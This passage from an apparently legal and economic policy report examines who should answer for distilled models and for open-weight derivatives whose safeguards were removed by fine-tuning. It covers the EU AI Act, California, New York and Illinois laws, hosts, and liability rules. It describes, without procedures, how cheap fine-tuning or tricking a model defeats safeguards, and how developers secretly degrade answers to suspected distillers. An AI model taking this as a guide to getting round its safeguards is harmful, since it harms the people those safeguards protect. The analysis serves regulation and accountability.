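Parts of the advisory are puzzling. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1. Readers without the underlying evidence can't tell whether the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or made a mistake. Moonshot's alleged sources include GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have run on its own computers without opening an account.

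### Bans, blacklists and safeguards

The clearest penalty so far is the loss of accounts, which proxy services can replace. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic had not announced any lawsuits by the day after its February announcement. American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation, according to *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026). ASIS International reports that the Trump administration was exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but Lawfare doubted that the administration's plan would frighten Chinese labs.

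When the United States blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026, it also listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling* reports that the Commerce Department cited a "significant risk" that Apex was or could become involved in chip smuggling. Distillation was not the stated reason. Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* says the department did not detail any specific violation by Apex. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

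Officials may also have had distillation in mind, but a penalty announced for something else does little to warn other labs against copying models. As of late November, no government appears to have penalised any of the named firms explicitly for distillation.

The agencies' three immediate recommendations to American developers were to detect suspicious requests, subtly alter the answers to them, and share information with other companies. These measures mostly aim to deny distillers useful data, so they can work even when nobody has identified the lab responsible. Anthropic said in October that early results showed its safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, EconoTimes reports. Such measures can also harm innocent customers, and Anthropic acknowledged that its filters might block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. Customers can complain about a blocked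 request, but they might never find out that a developer had secretly made their answers worse.

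## Laws that name the responsible party

A government that knows who trained, altered and uploaded a dangerous model can punish only those who broke a law. As of the end of 2026, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 impose duties on the developers of powerful models. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. None of the four has a clear rule on who is responsible for harm caused by a derivative model, so responsibility depends on how each law defines the parties it regulates.

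### The one-third rule

The AI Act places its main duties for general-purpose models on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A company that pays a contractor to train its model is therefore still the provider. The Act applies wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

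Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the EU AI Act doesn't settle who is responsible once somebody else has modified the model. The European Commission tried to fill this gap in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under the guidelines, a fine-tuner becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models). The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

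For a base model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations. Eight B200 chips, at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, would take about 44 years to reach it. Three days of fine-tuning on those chips uses about 2 × 10^21 operations, or one five-thousandth of the threshold. A customer with as many chips as INF Tech could reach it in about eight weeks, but few people who want to remove a model's safeguards would need that much computation. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the threshold and describes it as "primarily forward-looking".

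The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more computing for a larger model, and it didn't want to discourage people from modifying small ones. As a result, the threshold is highest for the models that took the most computing to train, which tend to be the most capable. A fine-tuner who can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took uses a fixed threshold instead. If the original model counts as a systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations, that threshold is a third of 10^25. In the example, this would lower the threshold from 10^25 to about 3.3 × 10^24.

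The test works less well for other ways of making a derivative. Merging two models takes almost no computing. Under the guidelines, the computing used to train both original models counts towards whether the merged model poses a systemic risk, but it is unclear whether it also counts towards the one-third line. Distillation is simpler, because a developer that distils another company's model trains a new one and is the provider if it puts the new model on the market. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the base developer's own service, the base developer may count as the modifier, since it controls the weights.

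### Below the line

In the invented case at the start, the fine-tuners who taught a large firm's model to comply with dangerous requests would almost certainly fall below the threshold. The firm would still be the provider of the model it released, but the guidelines do not make it the provider of the altered version.

The original provider might still have to answer for poor preparation, because the provider of a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce the model's risks for as long as it is in use. The Commission says it makes heavy modifiers responsible partly because the original provider could not reasonably foresee how they would change the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee some effects of light fine-tuning, most obviously the removal of safeguards. On this reading, the Commission could fine the original provider for a careless risk assessment, though not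 for the harm itself.

The Commission could also pursue the fine-tuners, because the one-third line is only indicative and removing safeguards might significantly change the systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge describes the assessment as case by case. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats the line as the boundary and tells developers that most fine-tuning will not make them providers. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the line may move. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of computing thresholds, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

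Some fine-tuners may be outside the model rules. A model counts as on the market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not they charge for it. A hobbyist who uploads a file anonymously could argue that the upload was not commercial.

A fine-tuner may have other duties if it builds a product. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the provider of an AI system and the provider of the model inside it can be different companies, each with its own obligations. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) says that someone who modifies a system so that it becomes high-risk, such as a tool for screening job applicants, may become its provider. But Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that amendments in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for products.

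The same amendments introduced a ban that applies directly to small fine-tuners. From 2 December 2026, nobody may put an AI system on the EU market to create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers marketing a system without reasonable measures to prevent this, and using a system for this purpose. It has no computing threshold, so it matters less who trained the original model.

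Since August 2026, providers have had to design AI agents to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. Mayer Brown reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, agents must also disclose on whose behalf they are acting. This could occasionally help investigators, but someone able to remove a model's safeguards could presumably remove the disclosure too.

The Commission's guidelines do not apply to liability law, which governs compensation for victims. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer, however little computing power they used. But the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it may not apply to the same hobbyist.

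### Open weights, leaks and fines in Europe

A provider that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model or, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify, the licence must let anyone use, alter and redistribute the model without paying. A research-only licence does not qualify, although the Commission allows proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

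These exemptions do not apply to systemic-risk models, so the developer of a base model trained with more than 10^25 operations generally keeps all its duties. Below that threshold, investigators could find that a foreign developer has no representative in the EU and no technical file to hand over.

A developer can also pass the role of provider to another company. If the developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly forbids its distribution and use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider. This makes sense when that company is known and solvent. But if someone ignores the restriction and uploads the weights anonymously, the developer has a good argument that it is not responsible, and the authorities may have nobody else to pursue.

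Providers of systemic-risk models must protect the weights and report serious incidents. The European Commission counts theft of the weights as a serious incident, even if nobody has been harmed yet. If a provider reports a theft promptly, the search for the thief could start before copies spread.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million. The Commission can also demand that a provider recall a model from the market. Rules published on EUR-Lex allow it to request a model's weights for an evaluation, which could make a provenance test possible. For now, it prefers to talk to companies first and use its formal powers if that fails, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose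 AI models under AI Act*.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three American state laws cover fewer developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the California law regulates anyone who trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York and Illinois use the same threshold, which is ten times the EU's for systemic risk. The base model in the earlier example, at 3 × 10^25 operations, would be a systemic-risk model in Europe but exempt in all three states. Only a handful of models pass 10^26, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts expect more than 200 by 2030.

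Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), and the law has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, but the state amended it in March 2026 to follow California's more closely, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits starting in 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls these audits a significant step beyond the other two laws.

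All three laws require developers to publish information about their safety measures and report certain incidents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) allows fines against large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Violations include failing to publish a required document, missing an audit and not following the developer's own safety plan. A large developer that complied with the act would owe nothing under it if a derivative of its model killed someone. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. The act does not affect other legal remedies, so victims may still sue for negligence, but they would have to find a defendant and prove that its carelessness caused the harm.

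#### Derivatives

The Illinois act adds the computing for the original training to that for any later fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". New York's wording is the same, and California's is nearly identical. The phrase is ambiguous when the fine-tuner is someone other than the original developer. In three days on eight chips, someone could add 2 × 10^21 operations to an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 to train. That person would have trained a frontier model if the original training counts, but would be far below the threshold if only their own computing counts.

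The answer makes little practical difference for small fine-tuners, because Illinois reserves its main fines for large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York does much the same, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*. A hobbyist or small company might have to publish a report about its model but would not face these fines for failing to.

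New York's RAISE Act originally went further on distillation, covering some models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed this provision. A developer that distils a frontier model is now covered only if its own model passes 10^26 operations, though developers distil models mainly to save computing.

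#### Leaks

California requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Illinois has a similar condition, and gives the developer 72 hours to report once it reasonably believes that such an incident has happened. A leak like LLaMA's would therefore not be reportable by itself, even if the model were far more capable. By the time somebody is hurt, the evidence of who leaked the weights may be months old.

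The Hugging Face intrusion would probably not have been reportable in Illinois either. Nobody died or was physically injured, and the damage was presumably far below the $1 billion that counts as catastrophic. Even when an incident is reportable, the public might not learn of it, because Illinois exempts these reports from its freedom of information law.

#### Subsidiaries and owners

Illinois and California both add the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own, so a company can't avoid being a large developer by training its models in a subsidiary with no income. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A lender or major customer is not an affiliate unless it has control. The reported link between Alibaba and Megaspeed, as lender and largest customer, would not be enough on its own to make them affiliates.

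A principal that hires a front company to train a model might count as having initiated the training, so the law could apply to it if investigators discovered the arrangement. The Illinois definition excludes government bodies, so it would not cover an agency that trained a model in its own laboratory.

From January 2027, large developers in Illinois must also file the names they do business under and who owns them. A privately held company must list everyone who holds a stake of at least 5% or held one in the previous five years. This would make a chain of recent sales easier to follow. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the minimum revenue that qualifies a developer as large.

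### The vetoed attempt to cover derivatives

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that dealt directly with derivatives of AI models. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the models and their derivatives from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. A fine-tuned version would have counted as a new model, with its own responsible developer, only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to ensure that harm could be traced to the model or derivative that caused it.

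SB 1047's cutoff for fine-tuning was 30% of the threshold for a covered model, close to the Commission's one third. Below that cutoff, SB 1047 would have left the base developer with a duty of care, whereas the EU leaves it unclear who is responsible for a lightly fine-tuned derivative.

Opponents, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, argued that a developer can't predict every use others will make of its model. They feared that the bill would discourage companies from publishing weights, since a developer can't supervise a model after releasing it. Supporters replied that reasonable care is an ordinary legal standard and doesn't make a developer liable for every misuse. They also argued that companies able to spend $100 million on training could afford to test for catastrophic risks.

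The opponents' argument is more convincing for unexpected uses than for the removal of safeguards, because a base developer can test before release whether cheap fine-tuning removes its own model's safeguards. If it does so easily, it would be harder to decide what reasonable care requires, because the only effective precaution might be to keep the weights private.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then set up a working group whose report emphasised transparency and reporting, and Wiener based SB 53 on its findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. SB 53 does not include the earlier bill's duty of care over derivatives.

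### Hosts

In an example from the European Commission, one company develops a model and uploads it to another's repository, and the developer is the provider. The example doesn't help identify the provider when the uploader is anonymous. The state laws regulate those who train models, so a service that only stores them has no duties under those laws either.

More general laws limit what victims can claim from a host. The EU's Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for illegal material that its users store, as long as the host doesn't know about it or removes it promptly after finding out. Hosts must also give people a way to report such material. But a dangerous model isn't necessarily illegal, so a complaint about a hacking model might fail where one about a tool for making intimate images of real people would succeed.

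In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents people from suing a website over material that someone else supplied. It is unsettled how far this protects a website that hosts model weights. A host that also runs the model for users probably has a weaker defence, because it helps produce the model's answers.

Section 230 does not cover copyright, which is why copyright has been the usual means of removing leaked weights. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a host risks losing its protection from damages if it fails to act promptly on a valid notice from the copyright owner. Meta used such a notice to ask GitHub to remove a script for downloading LLaMA. This approach depends on the owner's willingness to send a notice, and Mistral chose to leave miqu online. It is also uncertain whether copyright protects weights. Copyright would be of little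 use against most derivatives of open-weight models, since the original model's licence usually allows people to modify and share it.

None of the four AI laws specifically requires a host to delete leaked weights. The Commission's recall power targets providers, so it is hard to use when the provider is unknown. A host that removes a file should keep the uploader's account records for investigators.

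### Four parties under five laws

The table applies each law to a derivative made with a few days of fine-tuning. It includes compute providers, although their duties to identify customers come mostly from export controls. "Nobody" means the law itself makes no party responsible for harm the derivative causes, though a court might still find someone liable under negligence or product liability law.

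| Law | Base developer | Fine-tuner | Host | Compute provider | Who answers for the derivative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (fines for model providers since August 2026) | Provider of the original model | Provider only after a significant change, normally above the one-third line | No provider duties for storing another's model | No duties for renting out chips | Nobody, unless the Commission looks beyond the one-third line or the new ban on sexual images applies |
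| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Safety disclosures and incident reports above 10^26 operations | Possibly a frontier developer, but exempt from fines unless large | None | None | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | None | None | Nobody |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Much the same, plus ownership filings and, from 2028, audits for large developers | Much the same as in California | None | None | Nobody |
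| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Reasonable care over the model and its derivatives | Responsible for a new model from 3 × 10^25 operations, if the cost exceeded $10 million | None | Identity checks on customers renting enough to train a covered model | The base developer, if it failed to take reasonable care |

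## Economic analysis of whom to punish

The four AI laws leave nobody clearly answerable for the harm a dangerous derivative causes, so legislators who want to fill the gap have to choose whom to hold responsible. Economists judge this choice mainly by how it would change behaviour before the next release and how much it would burden people who did nothing wrong. Five tests help compare the candidates: who caused the harm, who could have prevented it at the lowest cost, whom investigators can find, who can pay, and who can still undo anything once people have copied the weights.

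### Five tests applied to the unsigned model

In the invented case at the start, unknown people removed the safeguards from a large firm's model on chips rented through a reseller, then uploaded the result anonymously. The table assumes that the firm had lawfully published its weights.

| Test | Base developer | Fine-tuners | Host | Compute provider and reseller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who caused the harm? | Supplied the hacking ability | Removed the safeguards and published the result | Made copying easy | Supplied chips that many others could have supplied |
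| Who could have prevented it most cheaply? | Could have tested how easily the safeguards come off, or kept the weights private | Could have done nothing, at no cost | Could have screened the upload | Could have checked the customer, though the job looked ordinary |
| Whom can investigators find? | Yes, with a provenance test | Only through an email address and a rental account | Yes | Only if something links the chips to the model |
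| Who can pay? | Yes | Probably not | Perhaps | The provider probably, the reseller perhaps not |
| Who can still undo anything? | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Can delete its own copy | Can close the account before the next job |

The fine-tuners, the company that rented them chips, the download site and the model's developer all contributed to the harm, but some of them were easy to replace. The fine-tuners could have rented chips elsewhere or used another download site, and perhaps another open-weight model would have worked just as well. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) points out that each party's share is hard to prove when one company supplies the data, a second trains the model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it.

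*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the legal economist Steven Shavell to argue that liability should fall on the party that can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. But if several parties can each reduce it, any that the law leaves out will invest too little in prevention. Suppose models released with their safeguards removed cause expected harm of 100 a year. The site hosting them could prevent 20% of it by screening uploads, at a cost of 2. The developer of the base model could prevent 30% by making its safeguards harder to remove, at a cost of 10. Screening prevents more harm per unit of cost, but a law that made only the host liable would lose the developer's precaution, which would still prevent 24 of the remaining 80.

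Casper and colleagues note that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers who release weights can only make the job more laborious. They also note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models to disable their safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that training on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken safeguards. Some fine-tuners may therefore release a dangerous model without knowing it, although those in the invented case knew what they were doing.

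An actor's ability to pay affects deterrence as well as compensation. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI legal advice, describes Shavell's "judgment-proof" problem: people ignore any liability beyond what they own. A fine-tuner with assets of 5 treats a liability of 100 as a liability of 5. If the chance of correct attribution is 30%, they expect to pay 1.5. Prison may still deter such a person, as *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (Dillbary and Miceli, 2023) observes, but only if investigators can find them.

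According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), once users have downloaded the weights, they can copy and change them without the original developer being able to see or influence what they do. An actor's ability to undo harm therefore helps a government decide whom to contact first more than whom to punish. A host that deletes a model within an hour may prevent thousands of downloads, whatever its share of the blame.

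The remaining tests conflict. The fine-tuners did the most to cause the harm and could most easily have avoided it, while the base developer is the easiest party to find and the most likely to be able to pay. A government would pursue the developer if it mainly wanted to compensate victims, but would have to pursue the fine-tuners if it mainly wanted to deter others from doing the same.

### Four equally likely culprits

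A different problem arises when the suspects all play the same role. Suppose that one of four laboratories released a model, causing harm of 100 and gaining 50, and that the evidence points equally to all four. In the table, laboratories that are all liable for the same damages split them equally if they can pay.

| Rule | Guilty laboratory pays | Each innocent laboratory pays | Victims receive | Culprit's profit |
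|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquit all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Hold each fully liable, when all can pay | 25 | 25 | 100 | 25 |
| Hold each fully liable, when only one innocent laboratory can pay | 0 | 100 for that one, 0 for the others | 100 | 50 |
| Divide liability by probability | 25 | 25 | 100 | 25 |
| Fine the whole group 100 each | 100 | 100 | Nothing, unless the government passes the fines on | −50 |

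#### Acquitting everyone

When nobody can prove which suspect is guilty, criminal courts often let them all go. Dillbary and Miceli describe a 1999 rape case in Michigan in which DNA evidence pointed to identical twins. One of them was certainly guilty, but both stayed free because nobody could prove which one. The best argument for this rule is that no innocent person is punished, and the government has to find better evidence before it can punish anyone.

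Civil courts need less proof, but they too usually give the victim everything or nothing, depending on which side's account is more probable, as Pelled explains in *All-or-Nothing, or Something*. The main objection to such a threshold, which Shavell (1985) identifies in *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, is that parties whose probability of having caused the harm is always below it escape liability and so have less reason to be careful. A laboratory can avoid liability by making sure there is always at least one equally likely suspect, which keeps its own probability of responsibility from exceeding 50%. A laboratory that is always 60% likely to be responsible, by contrast, pays for every release, including the 40% that others made.

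#### Holding each suspect fully liable

Under joint and several liability, victims can collect the whole 100 from any liable party, which may then try to recover shares from the others. This protects victims when some suspects are bankrupt or missing. It can also bring out information about who was at fault. In an American case, *Ybarra v. Spangard*, the court let a patient injured during an operation collect jointly from several health professionals. Miceli and Segerson (2004), in *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty*, note that these defendants presumably knew which of them had been negligent.

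Rival laboratories usually don't know who made an unsigned model, so the same threat would extract less information from them. The main objection is that the penalty falls on whoever can pay. If three of the four laboratories are shell companies with no assets, the solvent one pays 100 even if it is innocent, and the shell companies have no reason to be careful.

Courts may also impose full liability when there is only one defendant and it is unclear whether its negligence caused the harm. According to Stremitzer and Tabbach, there is evidence that courts require only sufficient proof that the defendant's negligence made the harm more likely, and then award full damages.

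#### Dividing liability

Shavell and others have proposed that each party pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. A payment of 25 seems too low to stop a laboratory that gains 50, but the rule can work well for accidents. Let *q* be the yearly chance that a laboratory's carelessness leads to a harmful release, *b* the chance that someone else's does, and *H* the harm. If these chances are small enough to ignore the possibility of two releases in the same year, the laboratory's expected payment is

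(*q* + *b*) × *q* / (*q* + *b*) × *H* = *qH*.

The first term is the chance of any release, and the fraction is the laboratory's share of the blame. Their product is the harm the laboratory is expected to cause. If four equally careless laboratories each have a 5% chance of causing a release, each expects to pay 20% × 25 = 5 a year, which is 5% of the harm of 100. If one of them halves its risk, its share falls from 25% to 14% and its expected payment falls to 2.5, so it saves an amount equal to the expected harm it prevents.

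The result depends on the court noticing the improvement. If the court kept the share at 25%, the careful laboratory would expect to pay 17.5% × 25, or about 4.4, and would save only a quarter of the harm it prevented. The rule works even less well against a secret, deliberate release, because the court has no reason to raise the culprit's share. It is therefore better suited to leaks caused by poor security, which an inspector can assess, than to hidden, deliberate releases.

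In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California used market share in place of probability. Judith Sindell developed cancer because her mother had taken a drug called DES during pregnancy, but she couldn't tell which company had made it. The court allowed her to claim damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. They had sold the same harmful drug to many women, so over many cases each would pay for roughly the harm it had caused.

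An anonymous release differs in both respects, because three of the four laboratories did nothing wrong and there may be no later cases to even out the payments. Market share would also be a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with 60% of all downloads and excellent safeguards would pay 60% of the damages, while a careless competitor with 5% of downloads would pay only 5%. The *Sindell* approach would fit better if several developers had all published models with the same known flaw and nobody could tell which one a criminal had used.

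Sharing liability can also encourage people to do harm together. If each participant gains 30 from an act that causes harm of 100, someone acting alone would lose 70, but four people splitting the liability equally would each pay 25 and make a profit of 5. *Incentivized Torts* (Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard, 2021) reports laboratory experiments on group liability with over 200 people. Subjects could be just as likely to do harm under a liability rule as without one, and group liability could lead them to seek as many partners as possible. Several small firms that each contribute part of a dangerous system might have such partners, unlike an AI laboratory acting alone in secret.

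#### Punishing the whole group

Dillbary and Miceli point out that criminal penalties and fines don't shrink as the group grows. If every laboratory is fined 100, the culprit is certain to pay, and its profit of 50 becomes a loss of 50. This is the best argument for punishing everyone. The objection is that the innocent laboratories together pay 300. Dillbary and Miceli say they are not recommending the practice, but they find milder versions of it in mass arrests and police checkpoints. After protests at the 2017 US presidential inauguration, police arrested more than 200 people, including journalists and medical volunteers, although only a handful had smashed windows. Prosecutors eventually dropped all the remaining charges.

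The threat is also weaker than it appears in the table if several laboratories might release a model. Suppose that each of the other three has a 20% chance of doing so this year, and that the fine is ruinous, so a laboratory can suffer it only once. A laboratory that releases nothing still has a 49% chance of ruin (1 − 0.8³). Releasing a model raises its expected penalty by about 51, barely more than its gain. If the others' chances are 40% each, the increase is about 22, which is less than its gain, so the threat no longer deters it.

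Group liability works better when the members can watch one another. Dillbary and Miceli give the example of the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which lends to villagers who form their own groups and guarantee each other's loans. Competing laboratories don't choose each other or see each other's internal work. A chain of resellers is more like the villagers, because each reseller chooses its customer and can refuse to serve it.

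### Punishing everyone or investigating further

Miceli and Segerson compare punishing a whole group with punishing a single suspect, assuming that the group contains only one potential offender. If the aim is deterrence and investigators can only guess who is responsible, the two are equivalent. For example, if the culprit is one of four laboratories, fining each of them 100 or fining one at random 400 gives the culprit an expected penalty of 100 and costs the innocent laboratories an average of 300 in total.

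If investigators can pick the right laboratory 80% of the time, a fine of 125 on the one they pick gives the culprit the same expected penalty of 100. The expected cost to the innocent falls from 300 to 20% × 125 = 25. If society counts each unit wrongly taken from an innocent party as a loss of 0.2, the saving is worth 55, so any investigation that costs less than that is worthwhile. Miceli and Segerson prove more generally that punishing an individual is better for deterrence if the government can choose how much to spend on investigation and identifying the culprit better than chance is worth the expense. Their result requires the government to commit to the penalty in advance, and such commitment also helps in the model of Baliga and colleagues.

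Punishing the whole group can be the better choice if the aim is fairness, meaning that the guilty party gets the penalty it deserves. When investigation is useless, punishing one of four suspects at random reaches the guilty party only a quarter of the time, while punishing all four always does. So if any punishment is worth the harm to the innocent, punishing the whole group is better. Miceli and Segerson think this helps explain why collective punishment was common in ancient societies, which had no police and saw punishment as revenge.

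If laboratories can pay only limited fines, punishing more suspects can become attractive again. Suppose no laboratory can pay more than 100. If the enforcer fines only the leading suspect, who has an 80% chance of being the culprit, the culprit's expected fine is only 80. If the two leading suspects together account for 95% of the probability, fining both raises the culprit's expected fine to 95, but the expected cost to the innocent rises from 20 to 105. Dillbary and Miceli find that enforcers concerned only with deterrence will tend to punish more innocent people as the maximum penalty gets smaller.

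### Penalties for missing records

A government can instead punish companies for failing to keep records, check their customers' identities or cooperate with an inquiry. It then has to prove only that a company neglected its duty, which is much easier than proving who released a model. An old English rule was partly similar. Residents of a village where a robbery took place had to raise a "hue and cry" after the robber, and if they didn't find him, they had to pay for the victim's loss. Unlike a penalty for neglect, this applied even if they had tried hard to catch him.

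A company can comply with a duty to keep records through its own actions alone. Suppose a reseller saves 3 by not checking its customers, and the fine for not checking is 10. If auditors inspect half of all resellers, the expected fine is 5, so checking is worthwhile whether or not anyone ever releases a dangerous model. The records also help deter the real culprits by making punishment more likely. In the first numerical example, a releaser stood to gain 50 and faced a 30% chance of a penalty of 100. If complete records doubled that chance, the expected penalty would rise from 30 to 60, enough to deter the release.

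Punishing companies for failing to name the culprit would be riskier. The law professor Saul Levmore has suggested threatening each suspect with more than the full damages unless the group identifies the responsible party. Miceli and Segerson reply that this gives innocent suspects a reason to turn somebody in, but not necessarily the right person, and they consider the proposal impractical. Dillbary (2021), in *The Case Against Collective Liability*, warns that collective liability can lead those who know the culprit to keep quiet, lie or agree on a false story with others. Requiring companies to hand over billing records and access logs gives them less opportunity to make things up than requiring them to name the culprit.

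A reseller that knowingly helped the culprit would still rather pay 10 for missing records than 100 for its part in the release. Raising the fine for missing records to 100 would remove this incentive but could ruin a small company over a clerical failure. The government could reserve the higher penalty for deliberate destruction, though it would then have to prove intent. It could also require companies to deposit a copy of their records elsewhere before any dispute arises, so that destroying their own copy would not hide the evidence.

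#### Whether ignorance pays

Duties that depend on what a company knows reward ignorance. If a host becomes liable for a dangerous model only after discovering what it is, the host can avoid both the expense of scanning uploads and the liability that scanning may create by not scanning. A duty to keep specified records or make specified checks removes this advantage, because a company that fails to do so is in violation regardless of what it knows.

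A duty to identify customers can also shift the gap in knowledge further along the supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes research on the "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company can't see, usually just past the firms it has contracts with. A duty to identify only direct customers would therefore do little about chains of resellers. The law would have to require each reseller to learn who the final user is, or to make its own records available to investigators on request. Someone would still have to check that this information was accurate.

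*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests another incentive, modelled on American law on cleaning up polluted sites. Each contributor would be liable for its share of the harm unless it could show otherwise. Records would then protect an honest company because they would be its best evidence. But the rule is hard on those who can't prove they weren't responsible. A large laboratory could produce logs of everything it trained in the relevant month, whereas a hobbyist might have no records.

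None of these duties covers people who fine-tune a model on their own hardware and share it directly with other users, as the LLaMA leaker did by torrent. Strict identity checks at hosting sites might push more uploaders to share models this way. The duties are most useful when a culprit needs a company's help, as in any project that requires thousands of chips.

### For and against liability upstream

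If the base developer has to pay for harm others cause with its model, no one needs to find the fine-tuner. The developer is easy to find and usually solvent, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that model providers generally have more technical expertise and resources than the companies that build on their models. Publication is also the last point at which anyone controls all the copies. *Acting with AI* (2026) generally favours examining how people and AI systems interacted, but it accepts that strict liability (liability without proof of fault) serves victims better when evidence of those interactions is unavailable.

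*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses a defence developers might raise, which is that a user broke the chain of causation by tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards. The developer would have to prove who the user was and what they did, and possibly that its safeguards had been good enough. A company that runs its own model could search its logs, but one that had published the weights would usually lose the defence because it couldn't identify whoever fine-tuned the model.

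The main objection to making developers fully liable for harm from strangers' derivatives of their models is that it would discourage some lawful open releases that are worth having. Developers would weigh all of the harm but only the small part of the benefit that they can sell. Suppose an open-weight model is worth 200 to its users but earns its developer only 20, and strangers' derivatives cause expected harm of 50. A developer liable for all of that harm would lose 30 by publishing, so it would keep the weights private, and society would lose a net benefit of 150. If the expected harm were 300, keeping the weights private would be the right outcome.

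*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights doesn't address the real weakness, because researchers have also removed safeguards from a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by fine-tuning it through its developer's own service. It proposes liability for companies that deploy modified models and platforms that host models without verified origins. The comparison with closed models omits that a developer offering fine-tuning as a service has an account for each customer and can withdraw the modified model. The proposal would also leave the host as the only party that could be held liable in the invented case, because nobody knows who modified the model.

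Another approach assigns liability by control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) divides an AI system into layers, from the chips to the records of what it did, and would hold whoever controls a layer responsible when it fails. Being recorded as the system's owner would not make a downstream company responsible for layers it can't control. With an open-weight model, control passes from one actor to another. The developer controlled the decision to publish, but the fine-tuners controlled the safeguards by the time they removed them.

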